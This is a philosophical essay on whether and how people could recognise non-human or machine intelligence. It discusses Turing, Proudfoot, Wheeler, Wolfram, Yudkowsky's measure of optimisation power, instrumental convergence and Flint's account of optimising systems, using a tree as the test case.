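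People could devise a test for intelligence that does not test for likeness to humans, just as they invented the radio receiver, which detects waves that no human sense responds to. A sceptic might try to supply the proof by saying that any test people devise will be a human test. This is obviously true in the sense that humans would have made the test, but it does not show that the test would measure likeness to humans. Whether anyone has a test of intelligence that does not measure this likeness is a further question, but premise 2 assumes that nobody could.

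### Turing's "emotional concept"

In 1948, two years before he published the imitation game, Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Its last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and Proudfoot reprints the main passage in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. In that passage, Turing wrote that how far we regard a thing as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because only one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour.

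Turing then described an experiment with a "paper machine", a person who works through written chess instructions with pencil and paper. A rather poor player exchanges moves with someone in another room, who is either a second poor player or the operator of the paper machine. Turing, who had tried a version of this himself, wrote that the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had. Elsewhere in his report, he said that a person playing against a paper machine has a clear sense of facing a living opponent. The operator sees the same moves but is much less likely to have that feeling, because he has just worked out each one from the instructions.

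Turing said in a 1952 BBC radio discussion that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey work" and not as thinking. He added that one might even be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we do not understand. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (Proudfoot, 2022) gives a later example. When the computer Deep Blue played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

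On Turing's account, observers may fail to recognise an alien mind because they have worked out its rules and take it for a mechanism, or because its plan is so strange to them that it seems to have none. People are most likely to see intelligence in behaviour they can follow but could not have predicted, and how much they can follow or predict depends on what they already know.

This view is convincing as psychology, but it has an awkward consequence as an account of what intelligence is. Suppose a future neuroscientist understands brains so well that she can explain and predict everything her colleague says. She may stop being impressed by him, but he is no less intelligent than before. We can therefore lose the temptation to imagine intelligence in something that is still intelligent.

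### Proudfoot's reading of Turing

In this remark, Turing wrote as if intelligence were a special case, so he probably meant more than that every judgement is made by someone, which is true of all concepts. The philosopher Peter Millican thinks that Turing was warning readers against prejudice. Proudfoot objects that a machine succeeds in the imitation game precisely when the interrogator imagines intelligence in it, so Turing can't have thought that this reaction was simply a mistake. She concludes that, for Turing, the observer's reaction is part of the concept of intelligence.

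Philosophers call a concept of this kind response-dependent. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, uses colour and beauty as examples. On a response-dependence theory, a physicist's account of the light that a tomato reflects does not fully explain the concept of red, because a thing is red only if it would look red to a person with normal sight in normal light. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red under those conditions. The basic formula for intelligence is that a thing is intelligent if and only if it appears so to normal observers in normal conditions.

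For machines, Proudfoot took the observers and conditions from Turing's game. In her version of his criterion, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that allows any subject and takes place in the actual world. An average interrogator is not an expert on machines, because Turing excluded experts from judging. The actual-world condition excludes the lookup-table machine, which nobody could build. Proudfoot also replaced "if and only if" with "if", because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the test.

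Under Proudfoot's criterion, success in the game is enough for intelligence, but failure does not show a lack of intelligence. An alien mind could therefore be intelligent even if it impressed no interrogator, so the criterion does not help the sceptic.

The full "if and only if" formula would not help the sceptic either. If nothing is intelligent unless it appears so to normal human observers, then an intelligence they could never recognise is a contradiction, like a red thing that would never look red to anyone. The sceptic's claim that people would overlook an alien mind assumes that there is a mind to overlook, which the formula rules out. A person can hold that people are bad at finding alien intelligence, or that human reactions settle what counts as intelligence, but cannot consistently use the second claim to support the first.

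A common objection to the response-dependence view is that it makes intelligence depend on who is judging. Proudfoot replies that not everyone's judgement counts. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, and he designed his game to control for bias. The machine is hidden so that its appearance doesn't count against it. The interrogator also questions a person and a machine in the same way, so any tendency to attribute minds too readily should affect both equally.

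These precautions deal with the quirks of individual judges, but not with a bias that all human judges share, which is what worries the sceptic. Response-dependence also leaves open whose responses should count. A machine that bored every human might seem brilliant to judges from another species, and defenders of the theory would need a reason to prefer the human verdict.

### Wheeler's objection

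The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, but thinks Proudfoot attributes the wrong form of the idea to him. Wheeler distinguishes a *transparency* model, on which having a property consists only in producing certain responses in certain observers, from a *reference-fixing* model, on which the responses pick out a property that has an underlying nature. Redness may fit the transparency model. Water fits the reference-fixing model, because people first identified it by its being wet, colourless and tasteless, but something is water because it is H2O. A liquid could therefore look and taste like water without being water, and a sample of H2O would still be water even if it looked or tasted wrong.

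According to Wheeler, Proudfoot is committed to the transparency model because she denies that a machine's inner computation could be evidence of its intelligence. He sees two problems with this. One concerns an expert who refuses to call a machine intelligent because she understands its program. Wheeler thinks Turing would have said the expert was mistaken. But the transparency model can explain her mistake only by saying that she is not an average interrogator, which makes her wrong simply because she disagrees with novices.

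The other problem is that this view may be circular. Judging that a machine is intelligent itself takes intelligence, so explaining intelligence by such judgements might assume what it is supposed to explain. Explaining redness by sensations of red, by contrast, is informative because it does not assume that anything is already red.

The worry about circularity is less serious than the case of the expert, and Wheeler does not claim that it is decisive. The score in Turing's game is the number of times the interrogator is wrong, which anyone can count without a theory of intelligence. The expert, like the neuroscientist who can predict her colleague, has learned more about how a thing works, and it is hard to see why that should disqualify her from judging it.

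Wheeler proposes instead that interrogators' reactions identify intelligence provisionally, while its underlying nature is a computational profile, a pattern of processing that systems made of different materials could share. If someone inspected a machine that had passed the test and found the wrong profile, people could withdraw their verdict. This gives a sensible answer to Block's lookup-table machine and allows for an alien mind that has the right profile but does not seem intelligent to human judges.

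But the proposal works only if there is a single profile to find. If the clever behaviour of people, octopuses and machines came from several unrelated kinds of processing, human reactions would not pick out any one thing. And if researchers took the profile entirely from human examples, they would have to deny intelligence to a very capable alien that worked on other principles. They would still be using a human standard, but applying it to the mechanism behind the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself.

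### Wolfram and the weather

Wolfram thinks that alien intelligence is plentiful, and that only a human standard separates it from what people ordinarily call intelligence. He came to this view through experiments with very simple programs called cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. One of these programs, rule 30, produces an irregular pattern from a single black cell, and the successive colours of the middle cell look random. Another, rule 110, is *universal*, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

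Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is a generalisation from many such examples, not a theorem. It treats every natural process as a computation that turns one state into the next. Some of these computations are obviously simple, but the principle holds that nearly all the others, including the weather and human brains, are equally sophisticated, because they have reached the level of a universal computer, which is the highest level possible.

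The Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* applies the principle to an imaginary spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a distant planet. The craft sends a signal, the pattern changes slightly, and the craft responds to the change, until the two are having a kind of conversation. When the craft returns to Earth, a phone tower or a radio operator answers its signals. In both places a physical process turns one signal into another, and by Wolfram's principle the two processes are equally sophisticated. Wolfram argues that if the activity on Earth is an example of intelligence, then so are the swirling patterns and the Earth's own weather.

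Wolfram considered several features that many people would say real intelligence requires, such as learning and adapting, and found each of them in systems that nobody regards as intelligent. A stream in a sense learns and remembers, because the channel it carves in rock is a lasting record of its past and affects how it flows later. A fluid moving round a complicated object adapts by settling into a flow that minimises the energy it loses. He guessed that no general definition of intelligence exists, and that any workable definition will depend on rather specific details of human intelligence.

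Wolfram thinks people do not notice all this intelligence because it is not aligned with human purposes. He also argues that whether people see a purpose in a process depends on what they know. Someone who had never studied traditional mathematics, for example, would probably see no point in a system that produced the digits of π. He believes it is possible in principle to translate between a human mind and any other sophisticated system, because both can carry out the same computations, but he doubts that people could do so in practice with something as remote as the weather.

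Wolfram argues that a storm would only need to resemble human thought for us to call it intelligent. This differs from the claim that people are poor at noticing alien minds, because he does not suggest that the storm has a hidden plan. Physicists can already measure its movements, and better instruments would not help anyone find intelligence in it.

### Whether equal sophistication means equal ability

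The Principle of Computational Equivalence, even if true, does not imply that a storm can achieve what a brain can. A universal system could carry out any computation if somebody put it into the right starting state, but what it achieves depends on the computation it is actually carrying out.

Computational equivalence ignores how long a system takes and what it is working on, which are what matter for most purposes. Proudfoot recounts that in the 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said the Manchester computer could find the best move in chess by analysing every possible variation, but would need thousands of millions of years. With a program that looked only a few moves ahead, the same computer would have had a chance of finishing a game. The computer is equally universal with either program, but only the second would make it usable as a chess opponent.

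A system can also do a great deal of sophisticated computation without being able to bring about even a simple result. The weather is above Wolfram's threshold, but it doesn't keep a room at 20 degrees. A thermostat does, even though it follows one obviously simple rule and so falls below the threshold. This is no reason to call the thermostat intelligent.

Wolfram could reply that the right translation would reveal chess moves, or anything else, in the movements of a storm. But the translator would have to compute the moves. Suppose an engineer builds a device that measures the wind and prints good chess moves. If it would print equally good moves when connected to a different storm, the device is playing chess, not the storm. If she has instead arranged the air so that its movements compute the moves, she has turned that storm into a chess computer, but other storms still can't play chess.

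A better reply is that the comparison uses human goals. The weather does not keep a room at 20 degrees, but that is a human goal, and the fluid that minimises its energy loss does that perfectly. This makes ability hard to measure, because every system is perfectly good at doing whatever it does. But the fluid does the same kind of thing in every setting, while a person can win a game, repair a roof or find water, and can change methods when the first one fails. An observer can see this difference in range without sharing the person's goals. Wolfram's examples show that memory, complexity and a simple kind of adaptation are too common to be marks of intelligence, but they do not show that likeness to humans is the only mark left.

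### What it means for a machine to want something

Wolfram discussed these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the MLST podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, released on 11 November 2024. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human existence because it could develop goals that conflict with human values. Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), he also said that he was used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he thinks the universe is smarter too. The remark about the universe makes sense if "smarter" refers to computation, but would be strange if it referred to getting things done.

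Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed whether a machine can want anything, or whether the word merely projects human motives onto it. A chess program's move can be explained mechanistically, by the instructions that produced it, or teleologically, by an end such as avoiding the loss of its queen. Both explanations can be true of the same move. Wolfram doubted that talk of ends describes anything in the machine itself. Yudkowsky needed such talk only in a thin sense, which he had explained in an earlier discussion, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). If all possible outcomes are ranked from least to most preferred, achieving goals means pushing the future towards the top of the ranking. This definition does not require the system to have feelings or to resemble a person.

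One listener, who later wrote about the conversation, thought Wolfram had overlooked an easy solution. Wolfram had suggested that an AI might understand physics in a way that was completely alien to people but just as valid, while still appearing to them to obey the physics they know. If so, the listener argued, people can describe the AI in their own frame of reference. They can ask which outcomes it steers the world towards and whether they would like them, without knowing what it experiences or how it would describe its own aims.

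Describing outcomes in human terms is a good answer to the worry about translation, because a person does not need a machine's concept of a valley to work out whether the machine will flood one. The human description also does not make the outcome depend on human opinion, since the valley floods or stays dry whatever anyone expects.

The answer is less complete as a way of recognising intelligence, because a storm can also flood a valley, so steering towards an outcome has to mean more than causing it. If engineers built a dam, the storm would not adapt to get water past it, whereas a machine steering towards a flood might go round the dam or break it. The listener's proposal therefore depends on whether observers can detect that difference in a system whose purposes they do not already know.

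## The view that intelligence shows in its effects

Sixteen years before he talked to Wolfram, Yudkowsky suggested in a series of blog posts how to tell steering from mere causing. A system that steers produces results that chance almost never would, and an observer can notice this without knowing how the system works. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) called anything that achieves such results an "optimisation process", because he wanted to include natural selection and whole economies as well as individual minds.

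One of his examples was a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and hardly any of the ways to arrange them would give a car. Most of the arrangements that would run would still suit a driver less well. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, would nearly always stop it working. The Corolla is *optimised*, because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that give a working car. It is not optimal, since better cars are possible.

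The idea that intelligence is a kind of selection predates Yudkowsky's measure. Ross Ashby (1956), a pioneer of cybernetics, argued that human intelligence is basically selection, as when a chess player picks one move from all the legal ones. Yudkowsky's measure quantifies how narrow the selection is.

### Optimisation power

To calculate optimisation power, an observer ranks all the possible states by how much the process prefers them. She counts the states that are at least as good as the one it reached, divides by the number of all states, and takes the negative logarithm of the result in base 2:

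optimisation power = −log₂(states at least as good ÷ all states).

Suppose a machine controls the sluices of an irrigation system, which have a billion possible settings, and its goal is to send as much water as possible to one field. It chooses the 1,000th best setting. A random choice would have a one in a million chance of doing at least as well, so the machine has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation power. Each further bit halves that chance, and finding the best setting would take about 30 bits.

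Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Bits from unrelated problems can also be added, because the probabilities multiply. A machine that solves two such problems of 20 bits each has exerted 40 bits.

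The figure depends on the ranking. Suppose the machine's goal was really to supply a mill on another branch of the river, and half of all the settings would give the mill at least as much water as the one it chose. The same sluice positions would then score one bit, because a random choice would do at least as well half the time. If every other setting would supply the mill at least as well, they would score zero bits.

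*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with pizza. Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, while Bob likes pineapple and dislikes pepperoni. If each gets a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice badly, but an observer could not know this without knowing what they wanted. The supplement contrasts steering with prediction, which an observer can score by checking forecasts against what happens, whatever the forecaster wants. This helps in judging an alien only if people can read its forecasts.

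The measure also needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how likely each state would be if nothing were optimising. Yudkowsky thought that people often judge machines against the wrong baseline, comparing a machine's solution with what they could have found without effort instead of what chance would produce. They then give almost no credit to a solution that looks obvious to a person, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He gave this as one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress.

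The effects view can therefore explain why people judge intelligence by human-centred expectations, as the expectation view says they do. They use human competence as their baseline instead of chance, and they can correct for this.

An observer who does not know the preferences of a process might choose a ranking after seeing the outcome, which would make the measure worthless. After 30 coin tosses in a jumbled order, she could say that a mind wanted exactly that order. The chance of it was about one in a billion, so the imaginary mind would score 30 bits. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in a comment on *Optimization*. He wrote that unless something limits the preferences an observer may consider, she might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preference.

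Yudkowsky answered that a claim about a goal has to shorten the description of what the observer sees next. Saying that a tossed coin "wanted that order" of heads and tails takes as long as stating the order itself, and predicts nothing about the next 30 tosses. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" predicts everything that "it wants to land heads" does, and is simpler. Talk of goals is useful when an observer can interfere with a system and cannot predict its next steps, but can still predict where it will end up. For example, a chess player facing a much stronger program cannot predict its moves but can be fairly sure that it will win.

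### The alien machine

An observer who does not know an alien mind's goals seems unable to measure its optimisation power, because the measure requires ranking outcomes by those goals. *Optimization* gives a brief answer to this problem, which Yudkowsky expanded that November.

In Yudkowsky's example, an explorer lands on another planet and finds a machine of gleaming metal. Inside it are dozens of turning, perfectly meshed gears and flexible superconducting cables, which carry large currents without losing energy as heat. The explorer has no idea what the machine is for, yet it seems obvious that somebody designed it. Yudkowsky asked how it could seem designed when its purpose is unknown. If she has no standard for judging the machine, a heap of dirt might be just as good a design, and she would have no reason to single the machine out.

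He answered that she does have a standard, because she can recognise solutions to intermediate problems. The machine's builders had instrumental goals, which are worth achieving because they help with many different final goals, and she can see how well the builders met them.

The metal is the simplest example of this. Equipment made of hard metal keeps its shape, so a builder who wants the same thing for a long time can keep using a method that works, whether the equipment makes medicines or ornaments.

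The gears transmit force. It is often more efficient to generate power in one place and deliver it to where it is needed, and gears can do this whatever the power is used for. Most randomly shaped gears would fail to mesh or would fly apart, so few of the possible designs work. Superconducting cable solves the same problem for electricity. The explorer can therefore rank gears by how well they transmit force, and cables by how little energy they waste, even though she cannot rank the machine's finished products.

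Bostrom (2012) later called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. He also claimed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so the explorer could learn very little from excellent engineering about what the builders ultimately wanted.

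Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, started from a similar thought in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He argued that aliens would think in ways similar to ours because all problem-solvers face the same limits on space, time and materials, although he called his own arguments "very weak". The explorer needs to assume only that the disadvantage of wasting energy influenced what the aliens built, even if their thoughts were nothing like hers.

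*Instrumental convergence*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, states the inference in terms of probability. Its example goals include making paperclips, making diamonds and keeping a button pressed for as long as possible. The end results have almost nothing in common, but all require energy, and the best way to transport it probably varies little between goals.

Suppose, for illustration, that builders with any of these goals would have a one in ten chance of using superconducting cable, and that nature produces such cable on one planet in a billion. The cable is then 100 million times more likely if there were builders than if there were not. An explorer who began with odds of a million to one against builders should now give odds of 100 to one in favour, and she can do so without deciding which goal they had.

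One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's measure covers only the chance of getting such a good result *without* an optimiser. The explorer also needs some idea of what builders would be likely to produce. If the explorer knew that any builders on the planet would always achieve at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits would be evidence against builders, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. The number of bits therefore does not measure how strong the evidence is.

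Instrumental convergence applies to most goals but not all. As Arbital points out, aliens who wanted to make paperclips without superconductors would not use superconductors. Nobody knows whether superconductors are the best way to transport energy, and more advanced aliens might use something the explorer would not recognise. Superconducting cable is therefore strong evidence of builders, but its absence is only weak evidence that there were none.

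### Why the aliens' goals must have some order

The argument about the metal assumed that the builders' goals stayed the same for some time. If their goals changed at random from moment to moment, a durable machine would be useless to them, because they would want something else by the time they finished it.

Yudkowsky accepted that the explorer has to assume the aliens' goals are fairly stable across times and places. She need not assume that they want anything humans want, or that all alien minds want the same thing. If she saw them making cheesecakes year after year in many different places, she would conclude that they like cheesecake. Somebody who expected no order at all in alien goals could never reach that conclusion, and could not rule out that the dust on a desk was as likely to have been designed as the machine.

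He also conceded that nobody could detect a mind whose goals were pure noise. Such a mind could not achieve its goals either, and *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a physical reason. Suppose the position of a switch decides whether the world is saved, and nobody knows which way it is set. Someone can force it into the safe position, but by the second law of thermodynamics the disorder she removes from the switch has to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat. This benefits her because she cares about the switch and not about the photon. A mind that cared equally about every detail of the universe could not benefit from moving disorder in this way.

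Humans are not the only organisms with stable goals. A bacterium that swims towards sugar today will do the same tomorrow. The explorer can therefore assume that the aliens have stable goals without projecting human orderliness onto them. This assumption does exclude some imaginable minds, but those minds would leave no effects to recognise.

### Paley's watch and natural selection

Some readers objected that Yudkowsky was repeating the watchmaker argument. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley wrote that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker from how its parts work together. He argued that plants and animals, whose parts work together even better, must have a designer too.

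The usual reply is that Paley was right that living things are too well organised to be accidents, but wrong about what organised them. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Optimization* about the creationist who says, correctly, that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. Natural selection does not work that way. Mutations arise by chance, and selection keeps the useful ones, so complexity builds up over billions of years.

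With this reply, the measure still works, but it proves less. A high figure is evidence of an optimisation process, which could be natural selection rather than intelligence. Evolution has even produced gears and conductors. Young planthoppers, a kind of jumping insect, have meshing gears that keep their hind legs in time, and electric eels generate current and send it through the water. An explorer who had never seen an insect might credit the planthopper's gears to an engineer. The gears in the alien machine therefore show that something selected them, but concluding that it was intelligent takes more evidence.

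She could find out whether the machine reproduces, as an organism would. She could check whether making its parts required a furnace, since life on Earth uses metals but does not smelt them. She could compare it with other machines on the planet. If they were all alike, creatures might have built them by instinct, as bees build combs, whereas machines adapted to many different situations would suggest that somebody had thought about each one. This evidence would not be conclusive, because an alien equivalent of bees might have furnaces, but she could gather it without asking whether the builders were like people.

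Other readers thought the explorer was making a much simpler inference from what people on Earth know about which things they make and which they find. The alien machine looks like something people would make. One of these readers noted that a rubbish heap also looks unnatural, but that an alien who took it for a machine of unknown purpose would be wrong.

The objection is right that nobody can call a thing improbable without knowing what nature does unaided. Table salt normally forms cubes, so a perfect twelve-sided salt crystal would suggest a maker, but only to somebody who knew how salt crystallises. Wolfram says it can take specific knowledge to recognise that a regular crystal was not carefully cut, or that wind made a pattern in sand. An explorer who relied on what is normal on Earth could easily go wrong on a planet with different minerals. She would need to know some physics and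 chemistry and how they work in local conditions, but this is knowledge of nature rather than of human behaviour.

Shuffling a machine's gears stops it from working, while a shuffled rubbish heap is no worse at anything. This is the difference between them, regardless of how unnatural either looks. The same test explains why complexity is not a sign of optimisation. Specifying the position of every grain in a lump of mud would take an enormous amount of information, but nearly any other arrangement would make equally good mud.

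In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines moving a piece of metal around in an electrical storm until the storm charges a battery. The storm is complex, but on the effects view it would supply only the energy, and the optimisation would come from whoever found the right way to move the metal.

Calling gears good because they mesh involves a guess about their function. One reader correctly pointed out that holding together is not always a sign of good design, since a bomb's function is to fly apart. The explorer might well overlook an alien device that worked by falling to pieces. But she only has to guess what the gears do, not why anyone wanted them to do it, and she can test her guess by turning one gear and seeing whether the others move.

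Yudkowsky's example of a shiny machine full of gears and cables would work even if the machine did not look like the product of a human factory. A sceptic could still complain that this resemblance makes the problem too easy, so suppose that the explorer found no metal, only a mat of wet, translucent threads that ran for miles from a hot spring to a colony of something like moss. If she measured the threads and found that they carried current with no resistance, she would have much the same reason to suspect an optimisation process, although nothing in the scene looked human. However, she would think to measure the resistance only because she already knew that carrying electricity is a problem worth solving. The method can reveal solutions in unfamiliar forms, but it is much less help with problems that no human has thought of.

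### From optimisation to intelligence

Judging intelligence by optimisation power alone would give strange results. Hanson asked what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more than Einstein could, but he is no cleverer than before. Yudkowsky did not equate optimisation power with intelligence either, and his post ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

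"Cross-domain" refers to breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. If the rules had allowed Kasparov to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

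Yudkowsky compared an asteroid with a tiger to show what breadth adds. An asteroid on course for Earth could do immense damage, but with enough warning people could deflect it by painting it black, which would change the way sunlight pushes on it. The asteroid would do nothing to get back on course. A tiger adjusts by following someone who dodges and waiting under the tree that he climbs. But if he comes back with poisoned meat, the tiger cannot adjust, because nothing prepared it for poison. By this standard the asteroid does not steer, and the tiger steers only within the kinds of situation that it evolved to handle.

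Breadth alone does not exclude evolution, which has produced wings, eyes and immune systems as well as bees and beavers, so the definition also includes efficiency. Evolution can test designs only in living organisms, while an engineer can reject most bad ideas without building them. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky claimed that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. Nobody can test that claim, but the argument that evolution is wasteful does not depend on it.

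He first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but soon admitted that this was "handwaving". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations. But the extra 40 bits mean that the second mind hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computing, so it is probably much better designed.

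Different kinds of resources, such as memory and computing speed, are also hard to add together because there is no fixed rate of exchange between them. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. An observer could say that one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, but some pairs of minds would have no definite order.

Another difficulty is that a small target is not always hard to hit. A reader called Toby compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, every digit must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but the song is obviously the greater achievement.

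Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the trick at once. A searcher who tried strings at random, and learned only whether each one passed or failed, would find it harder than the song. This reply correctly defends the measure, but it confirms that the number of bits does not measure intelligence. A broken machine that prints only zeros would score nearly ten million bits. An observer can avoid mistaking this for intelligence by applying the rule about the coin that always lands heads, since "it prints zeros" fully explains the output without a goal.

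Optimisation power can also greatly understate intelligence. Another reader described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search of the universe for evidence that the coin survived. Measured by its goal, the AI has exerted slightly less than one bit of optimisation power, because an ordinary toss would have satisfied the goal about half the time. The instrumental goals are far better evidence of intelligence here than the final goal, since anyone who saw the sphere would suspect an intelligence without knowing about the coin.

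An observer cannot recognise intelligence from its effects if a machine has no means of acting. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's definition, readers asked whether Deep Blue would still be intelligent if it had no way to communicate its moves, and how anyone could then tell it from a metal box. One of them joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player, if only it could communicate. The joke is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hidden intelligence is common, but it does not prove that there is none. A machine could think brilliantly and do nothing, and an observer could discover this only by looking inside it.

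The explorer also cannot fully judge how efficient the makers were, because she cannot see their earlier failed cables. To find out, she has to find their workshops and rubbish heaps, or watch them face a new problem and count the attempts.

The effects view therefore shows that people could recognise an intelligence without sharing its goals or even knowing what they are. The sceptic was wrong to assume that only a likeness to people or animals could reveal one. But the explorer's conclusion depends on her beliefs about what nature could do unaided and on her assumption that the builders' goals have some order. If she is badly wrong about either, she may see intelligence where there is none, or miss it.

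## The tree as a test of these views

An observer could overlook intelligence in a tree or see intelligence that isn't there, and people use the tree to warn against both mistakes. Trewavas thinks that plants are intelligent and that people overlook it, and someone who agrees might conclude that people could overlook an intelligent machine too. Other biologists think that a tree does remarkable things without intelligence. In their view, nothing in the tree works out what to do when it grows towards the light, seals its wounds or sheds its leaves before winter. This view might lead someone to conclude that a machine could also do remarkable things without intelligence.

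These two uses of the comparison support opposite advice. If the tree is intelligent and people have overlooked it, they should give strange machines more credit than they are inclined to, but if the tree succeeds without a mind, they should give impressive machines less credit than they are inclined to.

Both arguments depend on whether trees are intelligent. One requires that people have overlooked the intelligence of trees, and the other that trees manage without intelligence. A sceptic who says that nobody can judge how intelligent a tree is can't use either argument, because by that view nobody can know that either premise is true.

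### A tree in a sealed cube

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint described what a tree does without first deciding whether it has a mind. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of end states, even when something disturbs it. To apply this to a tree, he imagined a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, containing fertile soil, suitable air and a single tree.

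1. The *configurations* are all the ways of arranging the atoms in the cube. Nearly all of them are a uniform haze of gas. A tiny fraction contain soil, and a far tinier fraction contain a living tree.
2. The *target set* consists of the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as it can. There is a limit, because a tree has to move sugars up and down its trunk. Branches can fork in countless ways, so the target set has many members, but it is still minute compared with all the configurations.
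3. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to the target set. It includes a seed in the ground, a sapling and a half-grown tree.
4. The last step is to disturb the tree. Moving soil, stripping leaves or cutting off a branch may change which full-grown tree results, but the tree goes on growing. Flint pointed out that it can even sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. Many broadleaved trees can do this, though most pines and spruces cannot.

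A sealed cube would eventually run out of energy and decay. Flint suggested either assuming an external power source or asking only what happens up to a chosen time.

Step 4 separates the tree from things whose end state changes when they are disturbed. If someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are rolling, they come to rest in different places. A satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in the new one. Flint contrasted his definition with Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on how improbable the final result is. A bronze cast of a tree would score well on Yudkowsky's measure because it is a very improbable arrangement of metal, though the credit would belong to the sculptor. Unlike a living tree, the cast would not regrow a branch that someone sawed off.

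Flint's definition is easy to satisfy. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone nudges it on the way. We therefore learn very little about a tree's intelligence by calling it an optimising system.

Flint treated optimisation as a matter of degree and compared the ball alone in the valley with the same ball helped by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone will leave the ball stuck behind it, but a good robot will lift the ball over. The robot makes success more robust in some ways and more fragile in others, since changing a single bit of its memory might stop it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

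Flint classed the robot as a goal-directed agent and the tree as only an optimising system. In the valley, he could separate the robot, which does the optimising, from the ball it acts on. He could not find a similar division in the tree. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it is not inside the cube making the seed grow. DNA is inside the cube, but every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters. DNA also does nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that supply them.

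A tree is also harder to redirect than the robot. A few changes to the robot's memory would give it a new destination for the ball. To make the tree grow leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the genes in all its cells at once.

One might object that a tree can't be optimising anything because it does not intend to grow. Flint replied that people expect a central mind with central intentions because that is how they picture themselves, and that even human minds are less centralised than they seem. The reply is fair, but it weakens his own reason for denying that the tree is an agent, which is that it has no separate controlling part. If human minds have no clear centre either, lacking such a part doesn't rule out being an agent, and an alien mind might be spread through its whole body.

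A review posted with the essay proposes a better dividing line between agents and other optimising systems. The reviewer complains that Flint never explains how they differ, and suggests that agency is optimisation plus learning. On this account, an agent can steer towards an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without the learning condition, the reviewer says, risks from "optimisation" would include pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI. Whether a tree is an agent would then depend on whether it can learn, which experimenters can try to find out.

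### Whether the tree or evolution deserves the credit

A tree scores extremely high on optimisation power. Suppose a tree has 100,000 leaves that all get enough light, and a leaf in a random position would have an even chance of getting enough. If the chances are independent, the leaves' positions alone give the tree a score of 100,000 bits, while the machine that set the sluices could score at most about 30. Counting the arrangement of the atoms inside each leaf would add far more to the tree's score.

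The tree's score depends on the baseline. It is extremely high compared with leaves scattered at random, but close to zero compared with what another seedling of the same species would have done in the same spot. Most of the 100,000 bits therefore measure how good the species' design is, and natural selection produced that design.

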